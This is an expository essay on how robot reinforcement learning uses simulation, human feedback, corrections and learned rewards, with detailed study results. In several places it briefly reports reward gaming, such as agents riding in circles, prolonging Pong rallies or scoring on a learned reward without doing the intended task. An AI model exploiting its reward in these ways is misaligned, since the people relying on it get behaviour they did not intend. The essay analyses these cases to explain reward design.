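When a simulated robot falls, the software puts it back on its feet and nothing breaks. Rudin and colleagues took advantage of this by simulating 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor (GPU). All the copies followed the same policy on different patches of ground. Each took 24 steps, about half a second of walking, and then the software pooled their experience and adjusted the policy. The number of samples in each batch was

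B = robots × steps per robot = 4,096 × 24 = 98,304

After 1,500 such updates, or about 147 million samples, the robots could climb stairs and cross obstacles. Each copy had walked for only 12 minutes of simulated time, for a total of 819 hours (about 34 days) across all copies. Training took less than 20 minutes of real time, and less than four for a policy that only had to walk on flat ground.

Parallel simulation saves time by using far more data. Smith and colleagues taught a real robot to walk in the same 20 minutes with about 20,000 samples, roughly one seven-thousandth as many as Rudin used in simulation. (They put Rudin's total at 14.7 million, but Rudin's own settings imply ten times that.) The tasks differed, since the real robot learned to walk forward on one surface at a time and the simulated ones learned to handle stairs. Even so, one real robot would need at least 819 hours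 to collect as much experience as the simulation did.

Adding robots eventually stops helping. If the batch stays the same size, more robots means fewer steps for each, and Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each robot took fewer than about 25 consecutive steps, because the algorithm needs several rewards in a row to judge an action. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots, but only up to about 4,000 robots.

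The simulator also did one of a trainer's jobs, which was to keep every robot practising at a suitable level, without anyone watching. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier one.

Since then, researchers have moved on to humanoid robots, which fall more easily. Rudin and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm that discards each batch of experience after learning from it. In *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues combined parallel simulation with an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience, and it learned a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under 3 hours on one GPU. Later that year, a team including three of the same researchers used FastTD3 and a related algorithm, FastSAC, to teach humanoids to walk on rough ground while the simulator pushed them (*Learning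 Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025).

*XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) reports the fastest result so far. XSoma, the program for walking, learns a model that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action, then trains the policy inside those predictions, about one second of walking at a time. The model runs about 65 times faster than the simulator. It is also a smooth function, so the software can calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward, while PPO has to estimate this from random variations. XSoma needed an eighth of FastSAC's simulator steps.

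| Source | Task | Hardware | Training time | Tried on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Four-legged robot, stairs and obstacles | One RTX A6000 | Under 20 minutes | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025 | Humanoid, rough ground (FastSAC and FastTD3) | One RTX 4090 | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground (FastSAC) | One H100 | About 9.5 minutes | No |
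| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground (XSoma) | One H100 | 2.5 minutes | No |
| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground (XSoma) | Four H100s | 0.77 minutes | No |

Bohlinger and Peters properly measured time to threshold. They took the threshold from an existing test and required the policy to meet it in three evaluations in a row. But they left out the time needed to start and compile the program, which is 20 to 40 seconds on a repeat run and up to about 3 minutes on a first one. The ground was also fairly gentle, with height differences of a few centimetres.

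At this speed, a trainer can contribute almost nothing during the run. A trainer giving feedback as often as the Bowling trainers did would make about 50 judgements in XSoma's 46 seconds.

A simulator can help with exploration too. A robot that starts each attempt with an empty hand may never pick up a peg by accident, and so never practise inserting one. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OmniReset, which starts simulated attempts from many different positions that a robot would rarely reach by chance. It uses no demonstrations or carefully tuned rewards, the usual ways of guiding exploration in such tasks.

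### When the simulator is wrong

All this practice is useful only if the simulated robot behaves like the real one. Small details can cause a difference between the two, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies for a humanoid called BRUCE were brittle on the real machine if the simulator left out backlash, the slight looseness in a joint. Rudin and colleagues gave their simulated robots a good map of the ground, with a little noise. The real ANYmal had to build its map from much less reliable laser scans, and the researchers limited it to 0.6 metres per second because it had trouble at higher speeds.

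The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that may include something close to the real ones. Rudin and colleagues varied the ground's friction, added noise to the sensors and pushed the robots every ten seconds. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares walking policies trained with and without varied friction by running them on a real robot on a wet vinyl sheet. The robot slipped with both when it walked backward, but it was steadier with the policy trained on varied friction. With that policy, it also walked over concrete, pebbles, grass and sand without falling.

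Randomisation may make a policy too cautious in the real world, because the policy has to work in every possible one. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Robot Trains Robot* and show how much real practice can help. They took a walking policy from a simulator, ran it on a small humanoid and adjusted only a short list of numbers that describes the robot's physics. Twenty minutes of practice on a treadmill doubled the robot's walking speed.

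A simulator can also rank policies in the wrong order. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours of walking, or more than three years in total. They then tried ten of them, ranging from fast to slow, on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, so the simulator had the main physics right, but the best policy in simulation came only sixth on the robot.

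So engineers have to alternate between the simulator and the robot. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which they train a policy, try it on the robot, find the simulator's errors, correct them and train again. A 15-minute run is useful mainly because engineers may need many of them. Each cycle also includes a trial on a real machine, which a fall can damage.

The argument that a learner can make its mistakes in simulation, where they do little harm, therefore holds for walking and for other tasks in which the physics is well understood and someone can measure and correct the simulator's remaining errors. It doesn't hold for soft or tangled objects, which are hard to simulate, or for the many real systems that have no simulator.

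### Learning on the robot itself

Without a simulator, a robot can still learn from a programmed reward instead of a human trainer by practicing on its own body, if it needs little enough data. In 2018, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues taught a simple four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk in about two hours and 160,000 steps (*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Four years later, Smith and colleagues needed about 20 minutes and 20,000 control steps to teach a more complex robot, the Unitree A1, to walk. Most of the saving came from learning more from each control step. The robot acted every 0.05 seconds, and between actions the software made 20 updates from stored experience. Too many updates on the same data can make an algorithm overestimate the value of actions it has barely tried, but simple changes to the neural network limited this problem. After 5 minutes the robot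 could inch forward. After 10 it took large steps and lost its balance, and by 15 it walked more carefully. It learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground, and also on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave the same model of robot a harder task. It started on its back and had to learn to roll over, stand up and walk, whereas Smith's robot had a ready-made routine for getting up. Their software learned a predictive model from the robot's experience and used its predictions to train the robot's behaviour, an approach that XSoma later applied to simulated robots. The robot rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within 10 minutes to resist light pushes and recover quickly from hard ones. A robot arm running the same software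 took 8 hours to learn to move balls between two bins at 2.5 a minute.

Lupu and colleagues have since made this kind of experiment easier to repeat. Their robot, the Open Ant, has 3D-printed legs and costs about $2,200 in parts. It learned to walk in about an hour with two very different algorithms, in five trials each. One was a version of Sarsa, the older method that Knox and Stone compared with TAMER, though the robot walked at only 2 to 4 centimetres per second with it.

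People still attended to these robots, though nobody judged their actions. Smith and colleagues picked their robot up when it strayed out of the training area, and set the reward to zero while it was in the air. Wu and colleagues moved theirs when it ran out of room. The Open Ant got tangled in its own cables and broke a leg once, which took 10 minutes to repair.

Hu and colleagues gave much of this work to another machine. A robot arm held their humanoid up by four elastic ropes, lowered it gradually as it learned to support itself, and lifted it back into position after a failure. Force sensors and the treadmill supplied the reward. With a similar setup, the humanoid took 15 minutes to learn from scratch to swing on the ropes, a task the researchers chose because the ropes are hard to simulate.

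These results show that a robot can learn without a trainer when sensors can measure success and the robot can survive its mistakes. The machines here were small or sturdy, and most had four legs. A full-size humanoid would need a stronger arm to hold it, and many valuable machines can't safely learn by trial and error for even 20 minutes.

### One demonstration in place of a supervisor

A trainer would need 102 eight-hour days to watch all 819 hours of Rudin's simulated walking. An agent with a trainer would need less watching than this, because it would learn from far fewer samples. But the trainer's time would still limit an agent that has to practise on many kinds of ground, with many loads and in all weathers, since a person can watch only one or two robots properly at a time. People also get tired, react at different speeds and cost money.

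In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefits of human supervision without needing a person to supervise. They studied when people step in to correct a robot arm, and wrote a program, AutoSERL, that steps in at similar moments.

AutoSERL starts with one recorded demonstration. A person marks two positions on the recorded path, one to which the robot can safely retreat and one where it is in firm contact with the object. The robot then learns by trial and error from a reward for success, while two rules keep it safe.

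One rule keeps the robot near the path. The software follows a short stretch of the demonstration that moves forward with time, and at each step it finds the position in that stretch nearest to the robot's hand. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres away, the software moves it to within 5 millimetres of that position. It does so only if

θ ≤ 90°

where θ is the angle between the path's forward direction and the direction to the chosen position. Without this check, the software might drag the robot back to places it had already passed.

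The other rule frees a robot that is stuck. If the robot is between the two marked points and has advanced less than 5 millimetres along the path in 20 steps, the software returns it to the safe position and replays the demonstration up to the point of contact.

Both rules switch off once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. In a drawer-opening test without this cut-off, performance peaked and then declined because the robot had come to rely on the corrections.

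Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks with real robot arms. They compared it with SERL, which uses the same learning method without interventions, and with HIL-SERL, in which a person watches and takes over the controls when necessary. Those two methods started with 20 demonstrations, while AutoSERL started with one.

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50 successes out of 50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50 successes out of 50 | SERL, successes out of 50 in AutoSERL's time |
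|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB stick | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

AutoSERL was faster than the human-supervised method on three tasks, equal on two and slower on one. Its policy could also improve on the demonstration. In plug insertion, the recorded demonstration took 99 steps and the trained robot took 54.

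Although this is good evidence against constant supervision, at least for short tasks with a single object, it does little to support learning from reward alone. SERL, the closest of the three to conventional reinforcement learning, failed completely on four tasks even with 20 demonstrations. AutoSERL succeeded because it had a human demonstration and rules modelled on human corrections. People also labelled the successes by hand, so someone presumably still had to see how each attempt ended.

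The comparison with HIL-SERL was also fairly narrow, because the objects stayed in the same place in every attempt. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues moved the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres. AutoSERL did better than SERL, but they did not report how a human supervisor would have done. They acknowledge that AutoSERL's recovery rule would work poorly on tasks that can go wrong in many ways, because it has only one path to follow. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system that learns when and how to intervene but still lets a person override the robot.

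The labour saved was also modest. HIL-SERL took 237 minutes for all six tasks, or about $120 of supervision at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for the hypothetical glass-shelving robot. An engineer could easily spend more than four hours choosing AutoSERL's marked points and distances. Replacing the supervisor makes more sense for a factory that has to teach hundreds of such tasks, or for training that lasts for days.

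### The work people still do

Conventional reinforcement learning takes a good deal of human work before the learning curve begins. Someone has to write the reward, and Seo and colleagues report that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, such as penalties for bad posture and badly placed feet. Each term needs a weight, and changing one weight can upset the balance of the others. Seo's team managed with fewer than ten terms, partly to make tuning easier.

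The learning algorithm also has settings to tune, and Haarnoja and colleagues warned in 2018 that tuning on a real robot could be prohibitively expensive, because extensive trial and error can damage the machine. Researchers therefore tend to tune in simulation, even when the robot will learn in the real world. Before their Sarsa trials, Lupu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of settings in a simulator, ten times each. They also designed the eight leg movements that the algorithm could choose from, partly inspired by how animals walk. Smith and colleagues limited how far each joint could move, and in simulation the robot made no progress without those limits. Both robots learned to walk from scratch, in that they began without a policy, but people had already ruled out many ways to fail.

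Hu and colleagues point out that resets can take up a person's time throughout training. Researchers have worked on this problem for years. According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), earlier systems learned to undo their own work, or practised tasks in pairs so that the end of one was the start of the other. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a newer approach in which coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) program a robot to reset its own task, check whether the reset has worked and try again if it hasn't. The agents also work on the reward's design. If such systems become reliable, they will remove some of the human work this objection depends on.

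Much of the engineering can also be reused, which is probably the best reply to the objection. After training ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues retrained policies for an older model and for one carrying an arm without changing the reward or the algorithm's settings. A human trainer would have needed a new session for each. Robots less like ANYmal required more changes. The smaller A1 needed different motor settings and lighter penalties, and Cassie, which has two legs, didn't learn to walk until the researchers added a reward for standing on one foot.

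## Human feedback combined with reward

The hypothetical glass-shelving arm learned faster with a trainer but levelled off at 85%, while the conventional arm broke many more glasses before reaching 99%. A natural compromise is for the agent to learn with a trainer's guidance early on and from a programmed reward later. Knox and Stone argued for this in 2010. They described human feedback as "rich yet flawed", because it carries more information but can be wrong, and programmed reward as "poor yet flawless", because it may come rarely but defines the task. The trainer should therefore influence how the agent explores, while what it finally learns should depend only on the reward.

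Researchers who combined human feedback with reward expected the combination to help most when an agent must explore for a long time before getting any informative reward, when it can easily get stuck on a mediocre solution, or when the reward is noisy.

Letting the trainer's influence fade depends on having the right reward. One robot's reward taught it to dive onto its head. If a trainer's influence had faded during that learning, no human feedback would have remained to discourage the diving.

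### Four ways to use a trainer's opinion

Knox and Stone began with a finished TAMER session, which produces Ĥ(s, a), an estimate of how the trainer would judge action a in state s. A Sarsa agent then learned the same task from reward. Ĥ can influence the agent's reward, its action values Q(s, a) or its choice of action, and a weight β sets the strength of that influence.

Reward shaping adds the predicted judgement to the reward:

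R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

Q augmentation leaves the reward alone and adds the judgement to the action values, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its estimates:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

Action biasing uses the same sum, but only to choose the action. The agent then updates Q from the reward as if it had chosen the action by itself. Control sharing is a cruder method in which, with probability β, the agent takes the action that has the highest value under Ĥ, and otherwise chooses as usual.

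Suppose the glass-shelving arm uses action biasing. It estimates a return of 0.50 for lifting the glass immediately and 0.45 for adjusting its grip, while Ĥ is −0.5 for lifting and +0.5 for adjusting. With β = 0.2, the totals are 0.40 and 0.55, so the arm adjusts its grip. If β shrinks by 2% after each episode, it falls to about 0.04 after 80 episodes. If the other numbers haven't changed, the totals are then 0.48 and 0.47, and the arm lifts the glass. Shrinking β reduces the effect of bad advice, and if the trainer was right, the arm will by then have had many chances to learn from the reward that adjusting works better.

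Knox and Stone used this 2% reduction for reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, but kept β constant in Q augmentation. If control sharing starts at β = 1, the trainer's model chooses every action in the first episode, about half of them after 34 episodes and 13% after 100.

### Why a bonus can change the goal

Adding feedback to the reward may seem the obvious choice, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose the arm earns 1 for putting the glass on the shelf, and the trainer adds 0.5 for every movement towards the shelf but says nothing when the arm moves away. An arm right beside the shelf can put the glass down and collect 1.5. Or it can draw back and approach again forever. With γ = 0.9, that is worth

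0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + 0.9⁵ × 0.5 + … ≈ 2.37

so the best policy is now never to put the glass down. In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging the agent for going back. The engineer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′, in the notation of *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), is

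F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of moves, nearly everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This assumes that a finished task has a potential of 0. The sum depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the position beside the shelf has a potential of 0.5 and the position further away has 0, then putting the glass down is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and moving back and forth forever is worth −0.5. The gap is 1, the same as without the bonus. The bonus can still speed up learning, because the agent gets 0.45 as soon as it approaches the shelf and doesn't have to wait for credit to pass back from the end of the task.

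Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proves that the form is necessary for a general guarantee. Any other bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the engineer knows more about the task.

This is awkward for human trainers, who don't think in potentials. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that it can be hard to find a potential that captures what an adviser means. Dynamic potential-based advice tries to automate this by treating the advice as a separate reward, learning a value function from it and using that function as the potential. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the guarantee held only after a correction, which removed much of the method's benefit in tests.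 A later alternative, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. Under its stated conditions, the agent still converges to an optimal policy when the advice is misleading, and it can learn faster when the advice is good.

Reward shaping with a fading β is another solution, because eventually only the original reward remains. Until then, the agent learns a slightly different task.

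### Eight methods in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested these four methods and four others on Mountain Car. They ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes. They used the models from two of their nineteen earlier trainers, one near the middle of the group and one the best. A method succeeded if it collected more total reward, or performed better at the end, than both Sarsa alone and a TAMER agent that simply followed Ĥ.

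| Method | How the agent uses the trainer's model | Result against Sarsa alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds it to the values when choosing an action | Better on both measures, with the most total reward |
| Control sharing | Lets it choose some of the actions | Better on both measures, second in total reward |
| Reward shaping | Adds it to the reward | Better on both measures |
| Q augmentation | Adds it to the values when choosing and when learning | Better on both measures |
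| Starting values | Trains Q to copy it before learning begins | Better at the end, but no consistent gain in total reward |
| Potential-based shaping | Turns it into a potential | Little effect |
| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the options | More total reward with the best trainer's model, much less with the typical one |
| Extra feature | Gives Q the predicted judgement as another input | Worse |

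The best methods nudged the agent towards the trainer's preferences and then gradually reduced that influence. Only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than a TAMER agent that followed the best trainer's model.

The trainer's help improved the agent's performance as well as its learning speed. Knox and Stone also ran Sarsa alone for 1,000 episodes, and by the end it took about 99 steps to reach the top of the hill with one set of starting values and 103 with another. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes still came out ahead. This goes against the idea that a trainer only provides a head start and the reward eventually brings every agent to the same level.

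Potential-based shaping has the strongest theoretical support, but it made little difference. A potential describes how good a state is, while Knox and Stone suspect that a trainer's feedback mostly describes which action is better within a state. Rating each state by its best action discards that information. Their bonus also left out γ, so it matches the potential-based shaping formula exactly only when γ = 1.

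The results also depended on the agent's initial value estimates. Sarsa alone did best when they all started at 0. The agent loses a point for every step in Mountain Car, so 0 is too optimistic, and the estimate for an action falls once the agent tries it. If a trainer steers the car towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fall first, and the actions the trainer dislikes begin to look better by comparison. Knox and Stone avoided this by starting the estimates at about −120, roughly the score of a decent driver. An engineer who added a trainer to a well-tuned conventional agent and left the estimates starting at 0 might have concluded that trainers don't help much.

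They also reported each method at the best of several settings, without showing how anyone would find that setting in advance.

### Feedback at any time

To address that problem, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested the four successful methods with a wide range of β values and added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Action biasing and control sharing again beat Sarsa and TAMER in both total reward and final performance, and they were less affected by poor choices of β than the other two methods. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole even at its best setting. Other researchers had mostly suggested reward shaping for combining human feedback with reward, perhaps because both are numbers that mean "good" or "bad". Knox and Stone concluded that it is better to use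 feedback to change which actions the agent tries than to change what it learns from the results.

In both the 2010 experiments and these, the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from reward. The 2012 paper also introduced a version in which a trainer can step in at any time. A β that only shrinks with each episode won't do in that case, because a trainer who arrives after 200 episodes would have hardly any influence. The new version instead keeps a record of where the trainer has recently given feedback. Each feature i of the agent's situation has a trace eᵢ between 0 and 1, which rises when the feature is active during training and decays when nobody is training. The weight is then

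β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + eₙfₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the f's show how active each feature is now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is a constant. In cart pole, control sharing used c = 1. If the traces of the features active at the moment average 0.9, the trainer's model chooses the action 90% of the time. In a situation far from anything the trainer has commented on, the figure might be 5%, and the agent relies on what it has learned from reward.

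The trainer began working with the agent either at the start or later, after 20 episodes in Mountain Car or 25 in cart pole. A session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. Both methods beat Sarsa in every condition. The weakest result was for control sharing with a late start in cart pole, where total reward was nearly twice Sarsa's. Unlike those of the earlier experiments, these results include the agent's performance during training.

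Agents that received human training from the start earned more reward over the whole run than agents that first practised alone. But when Knox and Stone compared the same number of episodes after human training began, the agents that had practised alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. So a trainer who joins late doesn't need to restart the agent's learning.

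This evidence is weak because each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

### A hundred pieces of advice

People had a much smaller role in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020). A simulated robot arm had to sort six objects by shape and colour onto two tables, using only a small camera image. At each step it could grab an object, move left, move right or let go. It earned 0.4 points for placing each of the first five objects correctly and 1 for the last, so a perfect episode was worth 3. If it misplaced an object, it lost 1 point and the episode ended.

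The conventional agent first took 1,000 random actions to fill its memory with examples. The human-trained agent took 900 random actions, and then a person chose the next 100. After that, both agents learned from reward alone for 300 episodes. The trainers were 16 to 24 years old and had little experience with AI. They could take as long as they liked over each choice, so reaction time didn't matter.

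Over 300 episodes, ten agents with human trainers averaged a total reward of 589.6 each, 59% more than the 369.9 averaged by ten agents without trainers. If the best possible score is 3 per episode, regret was about 310 with trainers and 530 without. The human-trained agents made fewer mistakes, especially early on, but both groups ended at a similar level, between 2.5 and 3 points per episode.

Moreira and colleagues also plot individual agents, which differ more. One conventional agent collected 266, while agents with three of the trainers collected 561, 604 and 630, improvements of 111% to 137%. But that conventional agent did much worse than its group's average, so the 59% is a better estimate.

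A hundred actions from the trainer could have such an effect because the agent learned from them repeatedly. After every step, it learned from 128 examples drawn at random from its memory, and at first about 13 of those would have come from the trainer. Random actions seldom sort six objects correctly, so the trainer's examples may have contained most of the early successes. One of the three trainers gave bad advice at first, and that trainer's agent lost reward before recovering.

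The difference between the groups is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but the printed p-values fit a test that treats the 300 episodes, rather than the ten agents, as separate samples. An agent's successive episodes are not independent, so the p-values overstate the certainty. Advice from a previously trained program worked about as well as advice from people, with a total of 606.7. This is useful when such a program already exists, but otherwise one has to be trained first.

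### Ten minutes with fifty trainers

Most studies of live training have involved fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers. *GUIDE*, from Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory, paid 50 adults $20 each to take part. They had no training and no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm.

The trainers moved a mouse up and down in a window to show how well the agent was doing, which produced a number between −1 and 1 at every step. The software assumed a constant reaction time of 2 seconds in one game and 1 second in the other two, and shifted the feedback back accordingly. It then simply added the feedback to the game's reward:

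r = r(human) + r(game)

Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the trainer's feedback. After 10 minutes the trainer stopped, and the network supplied the feedback for another 10 minutes.

In Find Treasure, the agent searched a maze and could see only the parts it had explored. It earned 10 points for the treasure and lost 1 at every step. Hide-and-Seek had similar rules, but the target ran away. The third game was a version of Bowling in which the agent chose the ball's starting position and curve before each roll. The conventional agents used DDPG and SAC, two standard deep learning algorithms, and learned from the game's reward alone. GUIDE also uses DDPG, so comparing it with the conventional DDPG agent shows fairly directly what the feedback added.

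In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of its conventional counterpart, and it matched the conventional agents in half the training time. It also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER, which ignores the game's reward, by up to 50 points. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents were exploring the maze more efficiently than the conventional agents, which caught up in exploration later. This fits the idea that people help most at the beginning.

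All the methods performed similarly in Bowling, with GUIDE only slightly ahead. In this version of the game, the agent makes one decision per roll and immediately receives a reward for the number of pins it knocks down, so it needs little help from a trainer in working out which decisions earned the reward. In a maze, by contrast, the agent may take many steps before it learns whether any of them were useful.

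*GUIDE* succeeded in the mazes with feedback added to the reward, although Knox and Stone found that this method works relatively badly. The learning algorithms and tasks were very different, and *GUIDE* didn't test action biasing or control sharing, which might have done better still. Adding feedback to the reward can also change the goal. A trainer who gives full praise at every step adds 1 point each time and cancels the penalty for taking time, so the agent has less incentive to finish quickly. The 15-second limit on each attempt limited this effect, but success rates wouldn't show whether an agent took a needlessly long route.

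The researchers also wrote a more informative reward for the maze games. It rewarded the agent for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it. They treated this as an upper bound on what human feedback could achieve, and GUIDE's agents came closer to that bound with some trainers than with others. An engineer who can write such a reward may not need trainers for these games.

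### Differences between the fifty

Before the experiment, each person took six short tests, including ones for reaction speed, mental rotation of shapes and predicting the path of a moving ball. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. This comparison is sounder than Knox and Stone's between their five best and five worst trainers, because *GUIDE* chose the top 15 by their test scores rather than by their agents' results.

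Averaged over all 50 trainers, not just the selected ones, GUIDE still beat conventional learning by a large margin in the maze games and led Deep TAMER by up to 40 points.

*GUIDE* reports a Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between trainers' test rankings and their agents' performance. A Pearson correlation can't be greater than 1, so the number must be an error, and the strength of the relationship is unknown. The mental rotation test and a similar test of fitting shapes together were the best predictors of agent performance.

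Trainers also scored inconsistently over time. *Pref-GUIDE*, a 2025 follow-up that reused the recorded feedback, found that the same person sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. Rising standards are a likely reason. A network that learns to predict the raw scores is therefore trained on contradictory examples.

*Pref-GUIDE* therefore uses the scores only to compare moments that are close together. It takes ten consecutive pieces of feedback, covering 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as better, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The software then learns a reward r that predicts these preferences through the Bradley-Terry model:

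P(A is better than B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the trainer prefers A. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a trainer can become stricter during the session without invalidating earlier comparisons.

The agents trained with the learned reward for another 50 minutes in the maze games and 15 minutes in Bowling. With the top 15 trainers, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparisons can correct for a trainer's changing standards, but not for inattention.

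A second version learns a separate reward from each trainer's feedback, lets all 50 rewards vote on every pair, and uses the share of votes as the label. This version did best in every game, and in the maze games it also beat the reward the researchers had written by hand. The 15 people with the lowest test scores supplied between 29% and 30% of the winning votes, almost exactly their share of the group, so their judgements were not just noise.

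But pooling feedback also costs more. In each maze game, one person gave 10 minutes of feedback, while 50 people gave more than eight hours in total. At $30 an hour, that is an increase from $5 to $250 per game. This may be reasonable for a reward that many agents will use, but it makes the hand-written reward look more attractive.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Earlier, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the programmed reward with one learned from comparisons. They showed people two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the answers, using the same formula with r added up over each clip, and a conventional algorithm trained the agent to maximise that reward.

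Learning from comparisons uses human time much more efficiently than live feedback does. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, which took them between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. They could work at their own pace, and each comparison took about 3 to 5 seconds.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agents learning from comparisons and used only to measure their performance. For reference, they also trained conventional agents on the true reward, and other agents on comparisons from a simulated trainer whose answers always agreed with that reward. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents with 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as the conventional agents, though learning from comparisons tended to be less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated trainer, agents did slightly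 better than with the true reward. This is possible because a learned reward can give credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, before the success occurs.

People sometimes improved on the programmed reward too. Those judging clips of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, were told to prefer ones in which it stood upright, and this worked better than the programmers' bonus for standing.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the conventional algorithm A3C and did about as well as another, DQN. A conventional agent rarely passes another car by random exploration, but the human trainers rewarded any progress towards passing. In Qbert, the human-trained agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even an agent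 trained on the simulated trainer's perfect answers did worse than conventional learning.

Each result with real people came from a single run, while the conventional results were averages of three or five runs, so a difference in one game could easily be luck. One of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

The method offers little to an engineer who already has a good reward. The agent still needs as much trial and error as a conventional one, which in Atari means thousands of hours of play, so it doesn't avoid early mistakes. People are most useful when nobody knows how to write the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

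The person has to keep making comparisons as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent later reached situations that the learned reward didn't cover. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The supervision was cheap, however, at about $36 for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

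*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to preference feedback so that the agent didn't have to start from random play. Without using the games' own rewards, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and played better than people in two. Some also scored highly on the learned reward without playing the game as the person wanted.

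## Human corrections during robot training

A correction shows the robot what to do just as it goes wrong. A person who compares clips only judges the agent's behaviour afterwards, so the agent still has to find better behaviour by trial and error.

HIL-SERL, short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning, combines human corrections with a reward for success. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to teach real robot arms to assemble a shelf, push memory cards into a motherboard and fit a timing belt. Training took less than three hours for nearly all the tasks. The results are good evidence that corrections speed up learning, but they don't show by how much.

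### How HIL-SERL works

An operator first guides the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for moving and turning the robot's hand, and marks the camera images in which the task is complete. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect, are enough to train a classifier, a program that recognises a finished task. The classifier's output determines the reward during training, so nobody has to write a detailed reward function. The robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success, and in some tasks it also receives a small penalty for using the gripper.

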